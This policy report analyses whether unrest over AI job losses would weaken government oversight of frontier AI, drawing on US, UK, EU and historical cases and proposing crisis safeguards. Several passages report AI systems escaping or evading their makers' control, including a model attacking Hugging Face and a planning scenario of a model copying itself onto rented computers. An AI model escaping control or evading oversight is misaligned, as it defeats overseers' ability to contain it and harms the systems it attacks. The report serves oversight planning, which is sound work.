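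The critics are right to worry about the findings, but CAISI was never very independent. The Commerce Department dropped a director within days. The ban on publishing probably did more harm than the move will, because outsiders can check a published result whoever the testers report to.

Prominence is an advantage because a tester who works near the president's advisers could warn them about a dangerous model on the day she discovers the danger. The hope that prominence will bring more money is less convincing, since Congress sets the budget and Kratsios already supported a larger one in July.

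#### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the centre $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, this would fund 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The workload has grown since 2024, when the institute had agreements with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Few politicians seem to want the budget to be this small, and the delay in raising it looks like the ordinary slowness of Congress. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly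 what the centre needed. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

### Britain, the European Union and China

| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | Commerce Department | Science and technology ministry | European Commission |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
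| Can demand access to a model | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Can have a model withdrawn | No | No | Yes, from the EU market |

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. It has more than 100 technical staff. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. As in the United States, this was a political choice unrelated to unrest. But the British institute kept its funding and continued to publish, so renaming an institute need not lead to the troubles that CAISI had.

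The institute's main weakness is legal, because it depends on developers' cooperation and ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the government's planned AI bill would make the institute an independent body. The bill has been delayed, so the institute remains inside the ministry.

The EU's AI Office opened in 2024 and had more than 125 staff by 2025, though many do other work, such as helping European companies adopt AI. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order developers to withdraw them from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The EU agreed on these powers in December 2023, after ChatGPT made such models famous but well before the backlash of 2026.

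The AI Office may have trouble hiring the staff it needs to use its powers, because EU institutions mostly hire EU citizens and pay much less than AI companies. Meta has also resisted the EU's AI rules, refusing in July 2025 to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply with them, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

In China, worry about unrest has shaped AI oversight. Since 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the government before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials use these checks largely to keep out forbidden political content. A government that fears unrest may therefore regulate AI strictly but do little to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. China's counterpart to the Western testing institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network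 of universities and research institutes that has no regulatory powers.

### Unrest in Britain and South Korea

Two countries have had serious unrest since setting up AI oversight bodies, though AI did not cause it in either case. When riots broke out in England in the summer of 2024, the AI Safety Institute was nine months old. The riots lasted about a week, and the institute did not lose funding because of them. In the same week, the government shelved £1.3 billion of spending on computing, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh and machines for AI researchers, because the previous government had promised the projects without setting aside the money. Tight public finances therefore did more damage to AI research than the riots did.

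South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024. Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and large crowds demanded his removal until parliament impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December, in the middle of the crisis, parliament passed a general law on AI that gave the institute a legal basis and imposed safety duties on the developers of very large models.

The passage of South Korea's AI bill during the protests counts against the idea that turmoil always crowds out AI oversight. However, the bill had support from both main parties and had already passed committee, so it needed little more from political leaders. Britain's climate bill passed during the 2008 banking crisis for similar reasons. The Korean protests were also peaceful and directed at one man, whereas mass unemployment would have required parliament to write much new legislation.

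### Alarm brought attention but not capacity

The United States had mass protests in 2025 too, mainly over immigration enforcement and Trump himself, but nothing suggests that they affected CAISI. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, was more likely to draw attention away from frontier AI, but the White House gave the subject far more attention during the war than before it, partly because the military was using Claude.

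Alarm about the models explains this attention better. Goldman describes how the Trump administration, which had opposed Biden's oversight, began to consider similar policies after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. In May, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to government drug approval. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two presidential directives in June as a turn towards caution.

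In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte cited the attack at a hearing that week as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. In September, after more reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked companies to agree to a voluntary safety pact.

It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the public, because the same events alarmed both voters and officials, and officials also had classified information. The policy change after Mythos seems to have begun with security officials' own fears. By autumn public anxiety was high enough for politicians to notice, but they might have acted without it.

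Whatever its source, the attention did not rebuild the testing centre. In November CAISSI still had $10 million, no permanent director and no permission to publish. The attention may also have done some harm. When few politicians cared about frontier testing, CAISI's specialists could sign agreements and release reports without much interference. Once Mythos made testing a matter of national security, the Treasury, the NSA and the White House all wanted a role. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also blames cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and the influence of outside interests.

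This may not have weakened American oversight as a whole. The NSA has far more money and staff than CAISI, and its secret tests of models' hacking abilities may be better. But outsiders now have less evidence to judge whether the government is testing models properly or acting on what it finds.

### How unrest might affect a weak oversight body

The American centre lost three directors in about 18 months without any unrest over AI. At that rate, it would have a good chance of losing another within six months of a riot even if the riot had no effect on it. If an oversight body is weak during a future crisis, people may therefore be too quick to blame the crisis. To measure the effect of unrest, one would have to compare the centre's losses after the unrest with its losses in ordinary years.

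A small body is probably easier to damage. If a government reassigned eight specialists to an emergency, an institute with 40 would lose a fifth of its specialists, while one with 120 would lose a fifteenth. The smaller institute may have only two people who can test for biological risks, and losing both would end that work. If it also has no permanent director, nobody may be in a position to object when a minister wants to borrow its specialists.

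However, unrest does less harm when it weakens a body that already has little influence. Halving CAISSI's staff would make little difference to public safety if officials were already ignoring its findings. The British institute could be a more serious loss because it has a large expert staff and no law requires the government to keep it.

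## The case that unrest strengthens regulation

Turmoil can also push governments into reforms they would otherwise have refused. Several major British and American reforms followed riots, a financial crash or years of public anger. If AI-driven unrest had the same effect, it would strengthen oversight, and premise 5 would fail.

### Using job losses to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, take this idea furthest. They think humanity's survival may require an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research, and they look for a political force strong enough to win one. Three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, had proposed letting AI accidents happen and using them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, while a huge one might come too late to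 help. A model that hid its aims until it was powerful might give no warning at all. They expect job losses to work better, in five steps:

1. AI replaces workers faster than they can retrain. Some don't even try, because they expect AI to take the next job too.
2. The losses come so quickly that workers blame AI. If they came slowly, people might blame themselves for failing to keep up, and governments could calm them with small concessions.
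3. Trade unions organise the anger, and small businesses and employers' organisations that AI threatens join them.
4. Unions in many countries press their governments at once, including in places where the layoffs have yet to arrive.
5. Governments agree to freeze AI at a level that no longer endangers jobs. This also stops the more powerful models that could endanger humanity.

The fifth step is the weakest. A government could protect jobs without restricting research by limiting how companies use AI, for example by requiring a human radiologist to read every scan. Sterri and Skjelbred think that would be dangerous, because investors would keep funding research while they waited for the rules to change, and much more capable models would then arrive all at once. So their plan works only if unions demand a halt to research, even though limits on use would protect their members just as well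 for now.

The plan also implies that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income, because workers will act only after automation has hurt them. Some advocates would speed up automation while others organised the workers it harmed. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this strategy might backfire if it became public. They defend it morally by pointing out that society lets firms replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But a ban would stop AI before many of those benefits arrived, which undermines the comparison.

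#### The risks they concede

Sterri and Skjelbred accept that mass unemployment could make other dangers worse. Misuse of AI depends partly on how many skilled people are willing to do harm, and there might be more of them if many educated people lost their careers. Economic collapse could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make it harder for countries to agree on a ban. Collapse could also raise international tension, increasing the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

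Job losses from trade and industrial robots helped nationalist and radical-right parties, which makes the authoritarian risk hard to dismiss. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that nobody could build a coalition to slow automation before workers felt threatened. They want enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos, and they think there is room for more automation because businesses have adopted AI slowly. However, nobody controls the pace of automation precisely enough to stop it at that point.

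#### Would the backlash come too late?

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that widespread automation should come before the most dangerous models, because frontier models cost so much that investors will want to see profitable products along the way. They are answering the objection that AI might become dangerous long before companies use it widely enough to cause mass layoffs.

Events up to the end of 2026 fit this poorly. Leading developers had raised enough money to build models that they withheld for fear of misuse, while American unemployment was 4.0 percent. Investors seem willing to pay for profits they expect later, and a product can earn a lot by helping workers before it replaces any. Sterri and Skjelbred allow for a backlash that begins when people merely expect to lose their jobs. But in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic message about automation made people want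 politicians to act, but did not make them more willing to sign a petition.

### Reform under threat of revolt

Historical evidence supports the general idea better than it supports this particular plan. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that rich elites in the nineteenth century feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises, so they gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them.

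In their model, the poor can threaten a revolt only in some years, perhaps after a bad harvest or a lost war. The elite can offer them money in those years, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger passes. A right to vote, once granted, is much harder to take back, so it works as a guarantee of future payments.

Suppose the elite can afford to pay each poor person 1 unit a year, and people value each year's money at 90 percent of the previous year's. With the vote, the poor would receive the payment every year, which is worth 10 units in total. Without it, they would receive it now and in any later year when they could threaten a revolt. If the chance of such a threat in each later year is q, that is worth

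1 + 9q

Suppose a revolution would be worth 5 units to each of them. If q is 0.8, the payments are worth 8.2 units, so the elite can keep its power. If q is 0.1, they are worth only 1.9 units, so the elite has to extend the vote. A rare threat therefore leads to more lasting reform than a frequent one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a full democracy only in 1919.

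A government that faced constant protest over AI might likewise keep paying generous benefits without creating a strong AI regulator, whereas a short, frightening burst of unrest might force it to offer something harder to reverse. But the model assumes that people can credibly threaten to overthrow the state. If AI took over much of the work of soldiers and police, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, that threat would weaken and the government would have less reason to make concessions.

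Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed. *Workers of the World, Unite!* tested their theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat, and found strong support for it.

#### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

The Great Reform Act of 1832 took parliamentary seats from tiny English boroughs and gave them to growing industrial cities. It also increased the electorate from 2–3 percent to 4–6 percent of the English population. Earl Grey, the prime minister, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

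*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests whether the Swing riots helped reform. Nearly all the riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. They then compared the constituencies by the share of seats won by the parties that favoured reform, the Whigs and the Radicals, after allowing for earlier results and local conditions.

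Each extra riot nearby raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points. Their share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent between the two elections, and Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this gain to the riots. That seems slightly high, because 0.47 points times the average of 9.5 riots is about 4.5 points, or a third of the gain. Other methods gave estimates two to five times as large. One used the walking time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began, because rioting had spread along the roads.

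Two checks make the result more convincing. The 1830 election was held before most of the riots, and the riots did not predict its results, so they had not simply broken out in places that already favoured reform. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, which suggests voters reacted to violence they had seen or heard about locally.

The rioters gained little. Farm labourers did not get the vote in 1832, and there is little evidence that they had rioted for it. The Whigs had wanted a limited reform for years, and the riots helped them win the votes to pass it. Riots over rent or benefits might similarly help to pass a frontier AI bill that the rioters had never heard of, if its supporters had it ready, but they might equally help any other group that had a plan.

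Violence also had less effect inside Parliament. On 22 March 1831 the reform bill survived a crucial vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck found that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members' votes more than violence did. Urban violence had some influence, but the rural riots had none. One reason may be that most members did not live in the places they represented.

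### Regulators that grew out of public anger

Before the late nineteenth century, Americans relied mainly on the courts to deal with harm caused by companies. By 1900 industrial accidents were killing about 35,000 people a year. The family of a dead worker received eight months' pay on average, and about 40 percent of families received nothing. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* that large companies had learned to defeat the courts by hiring better lawyers, delaying cases and paying bribes. Between 1887 and 1917, public pressure led Congress and the states to shift much of the responsibility for dealing with such harm from the courts to regulators.

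Glaeser and Shleifer explain why a regulator can succeed where a court fails. Suppose a safety measure costs a railroad $1 million and reduces the chance of a fatal crash from 5 to 1 percent. The railroad will pay for it only if a crash would cost at least $25 million in damages, because the measure prevents a crash just 4 percent of the time. An inspector who has a 50 percent chance of noticing that the measure is missing needs to threaten a fine of only $2 million. If the railroad can escape any penalty by spending $5 million on bribes and delay, it will do so to avoid the damages, and the threat of them won't make it adopt the measure. The fine still will, because it is less than the $5 million needed to escape it.

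This advantage depends on the inspector's chance of noticing a violation. If staff cuts reduced that chance from 50 to 10 percent, the fine would have to be $10 million, and the railroad would again find it cheaper to escape the fine than to pay it. Public anger can therefore create an AI regulator that achieves little because it has too few skilled testers. After the 2008 crash, Congress expanded the CFTC's duties faster than its budget. Historians also disagree about how far the public was responsible for railroad regulation. Gabriel Kolko argued that many railroads had wanted federal regulation to protect them from price wars.

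#### The Depression and the Securities and Exchange Commission

The American stock market crashed in October 1929, and by 1932 almost a quarter of Americans were unemployed. The Senate began an inquiry into Wall Street that March, but bankers dodged questions and refused to hand over records for 11 months. In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former prosecutor, who forced the banks to produce their documents. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*, Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, admitted to Pecora that he had sold shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. Another witness, Edgar Brown, said the bank's brokers had persuaded him to swap government bonds for shares and then shamed him out of selling as prices fell.

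Newspapers put the hearings on their front pages every day, and people wrote to the committee in support. Congress passed new banking and securities laws in 1933, and in June 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate the stock market.

Public anger was already intense in 1932, but the inquiry made little progress until someone who knew how to question bankers had their records. A similar inquiry into AI would need developers' internal test results and staff who could understand them.

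The result was also milder than many people wanted. The SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* describes calls for a drastic retreat from free markets. President Franklin Roosevelt instead had politicians and professors write more moderate laws, and he chose Joseph Kennedy, who had made a great deal of money manipulating markets, to run the SEC. Kennedy started with only a few enforcement cases. Some people suspected companies of refusing to issue shares to get the new laws weakened. AI developers could similarly withhold products from a country whose rules they disliked.

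In this report's terms, the SEC came from backlash, not unrest. Unrest at the time had other aims and was less successful. In the summer of 1932, thousands of unemployed veterans camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus for their war service. The Senate voted down the early payment, the army drove the veterans out, and Congress did not agree to pay until 1936.

### Peaceful and violent protest

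The form of a protest can change its effect. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. The activists' tactics influenced whether reporters wrote about rights or disorder. Coverage especially helped the movement when police attacked peaceful marchers. Civil rights leaders chose to protest in Birmingham and Selma, Alabama, partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers.

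In December 1962, about 5 percent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after the Birmingham protests, 48 percent did. In August 1967, after riots in many cities, about 41 percent named crime and disorder.

Voting followed a similar pattern. In counties near peaceful protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. To estimate the effect of violence, Wasow used the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Rain tends to keep people indoors, so places where it rained that month should have had less rioting for reasons unrelated to politics. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to decide that year's presidential election for Richard Nixon, who had promised law and order.

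That is a wide range. Rain also falls on whole regions, which may have been changing politically for other reasons. Violence does not always have this effect. Wasow cites a study by Enos, Kaufman and Sands finding that a riot in Los Angeles made voters more supportive of spending on schools. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Enos also warned against applying the results for 1968 to the present, because racial tension was unusually high then and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

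The Swing riots helped reformers, whereas the riots of 1968 seem to have hurt them. The difference may lie in who could vote. In 1831 the voters were a small, mostly propertied group who feared revolution and hoped limited reform would prevent it. In 1968 almost every adult could vote, few expected a revolution, and people who feared disorder could vote for more police. A modern democracy facing unrest over AI would be more like the United States in 1968. Its government might respond to peaceful marches by regulating AI developers, but it might respond to firebombings mainly by guarding data centres.

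Sterri and Skjelbred cite the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, as an example of the anger they want to use, but the outcome is a problem for their argument. Parliament responded in 1812 by making it a capital crime to break textile machinery, and the mills kept mechanising.

### What the successful cases had in common

| Reform | Time it took | What reformers wanted | Who could grant it |
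|---|---|---|---|
| Reform Act, 1832 | 22 months from the first Swing riots | Fairer seats and more voters | A prime minister with a majority and, eventually, the king's support |
| Federal power to set railroad rates, 1906 | 19 years from the first federal railroad law | Fair freight charges | The president and Congress |
| SEC, 1934 | 4 years and 7 months from the crash | An end to fraud in share dealing | A president with large majorities in Congress |
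| Civil Rights Act, 1964 | 15 months from the start of the Birmingham protests | An end to legal segregation | The president and senators from both parties |

In all four cases the state also kept working well enough to carry out the reform. But these cases were all successes, so they can't show how often protest succeeds. The Chartists, who campaigned from 1838 for votes for all British men, had six clear demands and gathered millions of signatures. Parliament rejected all three of their main petitions because its leaders saw no need to give way.

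A fast AI transition would probably leave too little time for the kind of ban that Sterri and Skjelbred want. If much more dangerous models came two years after the first mass layoffs, a single country might just have time to pass a law, but an international ban would take longer. Governments spent about five years negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and bringing it into force, even though the leading nuclear powers wanted it.

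A clear demand already exists. The Marketing AI Institute describes a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Having a demand ready before a crisis helps, as it did for the Whigs. But people who had just lost their jobs might care more about their income, and "superintelligence" is much harder to define in law than the right to vote.

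Of the conditions for reform, turmoil most directly threatens the state's ability to carry it out. The Federal Trade Commission, an existing agency, administered the Securities Act of 1933 for its first year, so the SEC did not have to start from nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office could do the same for new AI laws, provided they still had their specialists.

Finally, no single leader can grant a worldwide ban. Sterri and Skjelbred rely on unions to push many governments in the same direction, but China's only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party. China's leaders might still restrict AI if they feared unrest over layoffs, but they could do so by controlling how companies use it while letting research continue.

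### Does weaker oversight make AI more dangerous?

Even if unrest weakens oversight, premise 6 holds only if that oversight was reducing the danger and unrest does not reduce the danger in some other way. Suppose each new frontier model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe unless testers catch the flaw. Unrest cuts the share of flaws they catch by two-thirds, but it also disrupts developers, who release seven models a year instead of ten.

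| | Models a year | Flaws caught | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak oversight, before unrest | 10 | 30 percent | 7 percent |
| Weak oversight, after unrest | 7 | 10 percent | 6 percent |
| Strong oversight, before unrest | 10 | 80 percent | 2 percent |
| Strong oversight, after unrest | 7 | 27 percent | 5 percent |

Unrest makes the world a little safer when oversight is weak, because the slowdown matters slightly more than the lost testing, but it more than doubles the danger when oversight is strong. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of dangerous flaws real testers catch. But in 2026 the American testing centre could not demand access to a model or have one withdrawn, which suggests that the United States was closer to the weak case. Unrest there might do less harm by disrupting testing than by preventing the government from building stronger oversight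 by the time models become more dangerous.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne go further and argue that preventing small accidents could increase the danger, because without them the public may never support a ban. If they are right, good oversight could do harm by making people complacent. However, testing can cause alarm without an accident, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos.

Unrest could slow developers by making investors hesitate, deterring talented people from joining a hated industry, and leading towns to refuse data centres. But a slowdown would be less useful if it mainly affected careful companies in democracies while less careful ones elsewhere caught up. It could be harmful if developers kept improving their models in private and released them all when the protests ended. Sterri and Skjelbred see this danger in a ban that covers the use of AI but not its development.

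A strong state is not necessarily safer either, because it can use its capacity to speed up a dangerous technology. From 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, and it later promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics said its enthusiasm for the industry made it a poor regulator, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate agency. A government with plenty of money and skilled staff might similarly pay for larger AI models, or use them to watch its own citizens.

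Unrest seems unlikely to weaken all of a government's work on AI equally. A government under pressure would probably protect the uses of AI that help it keep order or fight, and move staff away from testing future models. After the English riots of 2024, ministers wanted more facial recognition, and during the war with Iran, American commanders wanted to keep using Claude. If unrest did weaken all of this work equally, less surveillance and less government support for AI development might partly offset the loss of oversight.

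## Ways to protect AI oversight during a crisis

Unrest could reduce four things that AI oversight needs: politicians' attention, money and staff, legitimacy, and the government's freedom to restrict AI that it uses itself. Most safeguards for these rely on decisions made before an emergency rather than during one. Governments have tried similar safeguards in other fields, and some were in place during a real crisis.

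### Rules that need no new decision

Officials must carry out a legal duty even when ministers stop paying attention to it. British officials, for example, kept working on EU directives during the Brexit years. A parliament could similarly require its testing institute to examine every frontier model before release, but it would also have to give the institute a right to see the models.

A trigger fixes in advance what happens under a given condition. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends "if-then" rules for public bodies that use AI. If a model gained certain abilities or caused certain incidents, tighter controls or a suspension would follow automatically. Xavier has not tested the proposal, but stock exchanges have used such triggers in a crisis. American exchanges adopted automatic halts after the crash of 1987. In March 2020, trading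 stopped for 15 minutes on four days because share prices had fallen 7 percent, and nobody had to decide whether the fall was bad enough. Triggers may be harder to apply to AI, because people agree on the level of a share index but testers may disagree about how dangerous a model is.

False alarms are therefore a bigger problem for AI. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also flags 5 percent of safe ones. Automatic pauses would affect about one safe model a year. If a second laboratory had to confirm each result, a safe model would be paused only about once in 22 years, but the number of dangerous models caught would fall from 1.8 to 1.6 a year. This assumes the laboratories make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they use the same tests.

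The EU's power to have a model withdrawn is the closest existing law comes to an automatic safeguard, because no parliament has to vote first. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that an alert from the Commission's scientific panel can start the process by prompting an evaluation. But under Article 93, the Commission "may" act, so officials still have to choose to (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission also describes talks with developers as its first tool of choice.

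In the United States, two congressmen introduced an AI Kill Switch Act soon after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, developers would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so. The secretary would probably also be dealing with any riots, which would distract from that decision.

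Britain is still developing its powers over AI. In May 2026 a group of MPs proposed letting ministers close data centres in an AI emergency (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). By September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous systems (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). The government tabled an amendment to its cyber security bill in October, but further legislation and a consultation would have to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Brexit held up work of both kinds. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of a power to halt deployment among ten gaps in British oversight.

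### Money and staff

Funding that covers several years can keep an agency running during a short political breakdown. Congress funds veterans' hospitals a year ahead, which kept them open in October 2013 when much of the federal government shut down for 16 days without a budget. Such funding would have helped the UK's Health and Safety Executive less, because its budget fell for most of a decade.

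Fees on companies could also fund oversight. Under Britain's cyber security bill, regulators could charge a regular fee and fees for specific work, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Gowling WLG, another law firm, says they could recover their full costs. But fee income can fall in a crisis, and fees can make a regulator too lenient with the companies that pay them. Independent funding also doesn't help if the agency's head doesn't want the money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't need Congress to approve its budget each year. But in February 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

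An oversight body could also keep a reserve of academics and former testers, who would need security clearance, a contract and regular practice before the crisis. In the spring of 2020, tens of thousands of former staff offered to return to Britain's National Health Service, but checks and paperwork kept most of them from starting work quickly. Many of the best candidates for an AI testing reserve work for AI companies, which might not release them, and they could not fairly judge their employers' models. It may be simpler to forbid other departments from borrowing an institute's existing testers.

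### Cross-party appointments and published evidence

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes independent forecasts of the public finances, shows how an expert body can survive a government that ignores it. The finance minister chooses its head, but a cross-party committee of MPs has to approve the choice. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Government bond prices fell sharply, Truss resigned within a month, and the next government published a forecast with its plans. In 2024 Parliament made a forecast compulsory for any large package of tax or spending measures and required the OBR to produce one itself if ministers didn't request it.

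An AI institute could be set up the same way, with a cross-party committee approving its director and a duty to publish its methods and main findings. It would lack the OBR's strongest backing, though, because bond investors would not raise a government's borrowing costs for ignoring a safety test. The 2024 law also exempts temporary emergency measures. A similar exemption in an AI law would remove the protection just when unrest made it necessary.

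Cross-party rules have been weaker in the United States since the Supreme Court let the president dismiss commissioners at will. Procedural rules have held up better so far, and a court relied on them to suspend the new vaccine advisers. These rules don't stop party leaders from attacking an agency, and such attacks did much to split Americans' trust in the CDC.

### Suppliers and fallbacks

The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic is evidence that a government can change suppliers under pressure, but the move took more than six months, which is far too long for an urgent safety problem. A benefits office could prepare a replacement by running on a second company's model for one day every three months and recording how many claims it processed. Xavier suggests reviewing dependence on suppliers on a similar schedule.

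British ministers would also need an alternative to foreign models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) points out that the country has no developer of general-purpose models of its own. Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company and would gain from a shift away from foreign models, told ITPro that shutdown powers solve only half the problem while the country relies on foreign technology. If an order covered all the most capable models, including British ones, the fallback would have to be an older model or a slower process that people could run themselves.

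### Deciding what to prepare

Preparing for one expected crisis can leave a government badly equipped for another. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method that defence planners already use. Planners work out what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without trying to predict which will happen.

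The researchers began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. The features can combine in eight ways, and they looked for a scenario to fit each combination. This gave them just under 30 scenarios, including unlikely ones.

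They then listed 65 capabilities. Each consists of an action and something to act on, such as "contain" and "a deployed model". A rater compares a capability with a scenario by asking:

- Does the scenario create a need for it? If not, the rating stops there.
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, on a scale of one to three?
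- How much harm would it do to others, on the same scale?

Suppose a model has copied itself onto rented computers. If a rater judges that the government needs to be able to cut off those computers, that no other measure would work, and that officials could not improvise the legal power in time, the government should acquire that power in advance.

In the pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each had a 95 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 would work would be 54 percent. If turmoil cut each capability's chance to 85 percent, the chance that all 12 would work would fall to 14 percent. Slight damage to many parts of government could therefore be worse than the complete loss of a less essential one.

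The researchers also measured how often a scenario called for a capability that a government could not improvise. This was true of 62 percent of the pairs they rated for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, but fewer than 40 percent for biological attacks and cyberattacks, where existing emergency services can do more.

These results are tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, used their own ratings instead of a panel of experts', and gave each pair at most two ratings. They put little weight on the exact ranking. The figures may also be too optimistic for a government facing unrest, because the raters assumed a generally competent government and none of the scenario features describes how busy or divided it is. Someone could extend the method by rating every pair again, assuming a month in which ministers, lawyers and police are all busy elsewhere.

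Coordination ranked near the top of the capabilities under most ranking methods, and it is cheap. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking beforehand that officials know whom to call at developers and allied regulators. Britain still falls short, since the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation there.

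The pilot describes what a government would need, but not what any government has. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, could supply some of the missing half. It sorts measurements of a country into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity covers what helps straight after a shock, such as trained emergency workers and stocks of medicine.
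- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term protection, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A trial using public data on Australia pointed to shortages of cyber security staff and a need for larger medical stockpiles. It couldn't establish whether the country was resilient enough, because there was no agreed standard for resilience. The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI because definitions of it were still too vague, although the pilot found governments least able to improvise in that kind of crisis.

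### A pause ordered in August

In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee wanted to hold a hearing on AI security but had to wait for Parliament to return, as a letter from the AI minister confirms (Narayan, 2026). The hearing took place on 13 October, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A four-week delay is tolerable for a hearing but may be too long when a government has to respond to a dangerous model. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster than governments are set up to handle.

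In a hypothetical country that has prepared for a crisis, a law passed the year before lets the head of its AI institute pause a model for 14 days if two laboratories find that it has crossed a published danger threshold. The head can renew the pause once. After that, it lapses unless parliament, which is away until 1 September, approves it.

On 3 August, riots over layoffs break out in six cities and the police cancel all leave. Two days later, the institute's testers discover that a popular AI agent will break into hospital computers if a user words the request in a certain way. A second laboratory confirms this on 7 August, and the head of the institute signs the order that evening without having to find a minister or recall parliament.

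She doesn't need the police either, unless a company refuses and someone has to enter a building. The order goes to the developer and to the cloud companies that run the model, and each faces a daily fine until it complies. The developer first calls the institute on a secure line, because someone could use a forged order as an attack, a danger that TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, raised with Computer Weekly.

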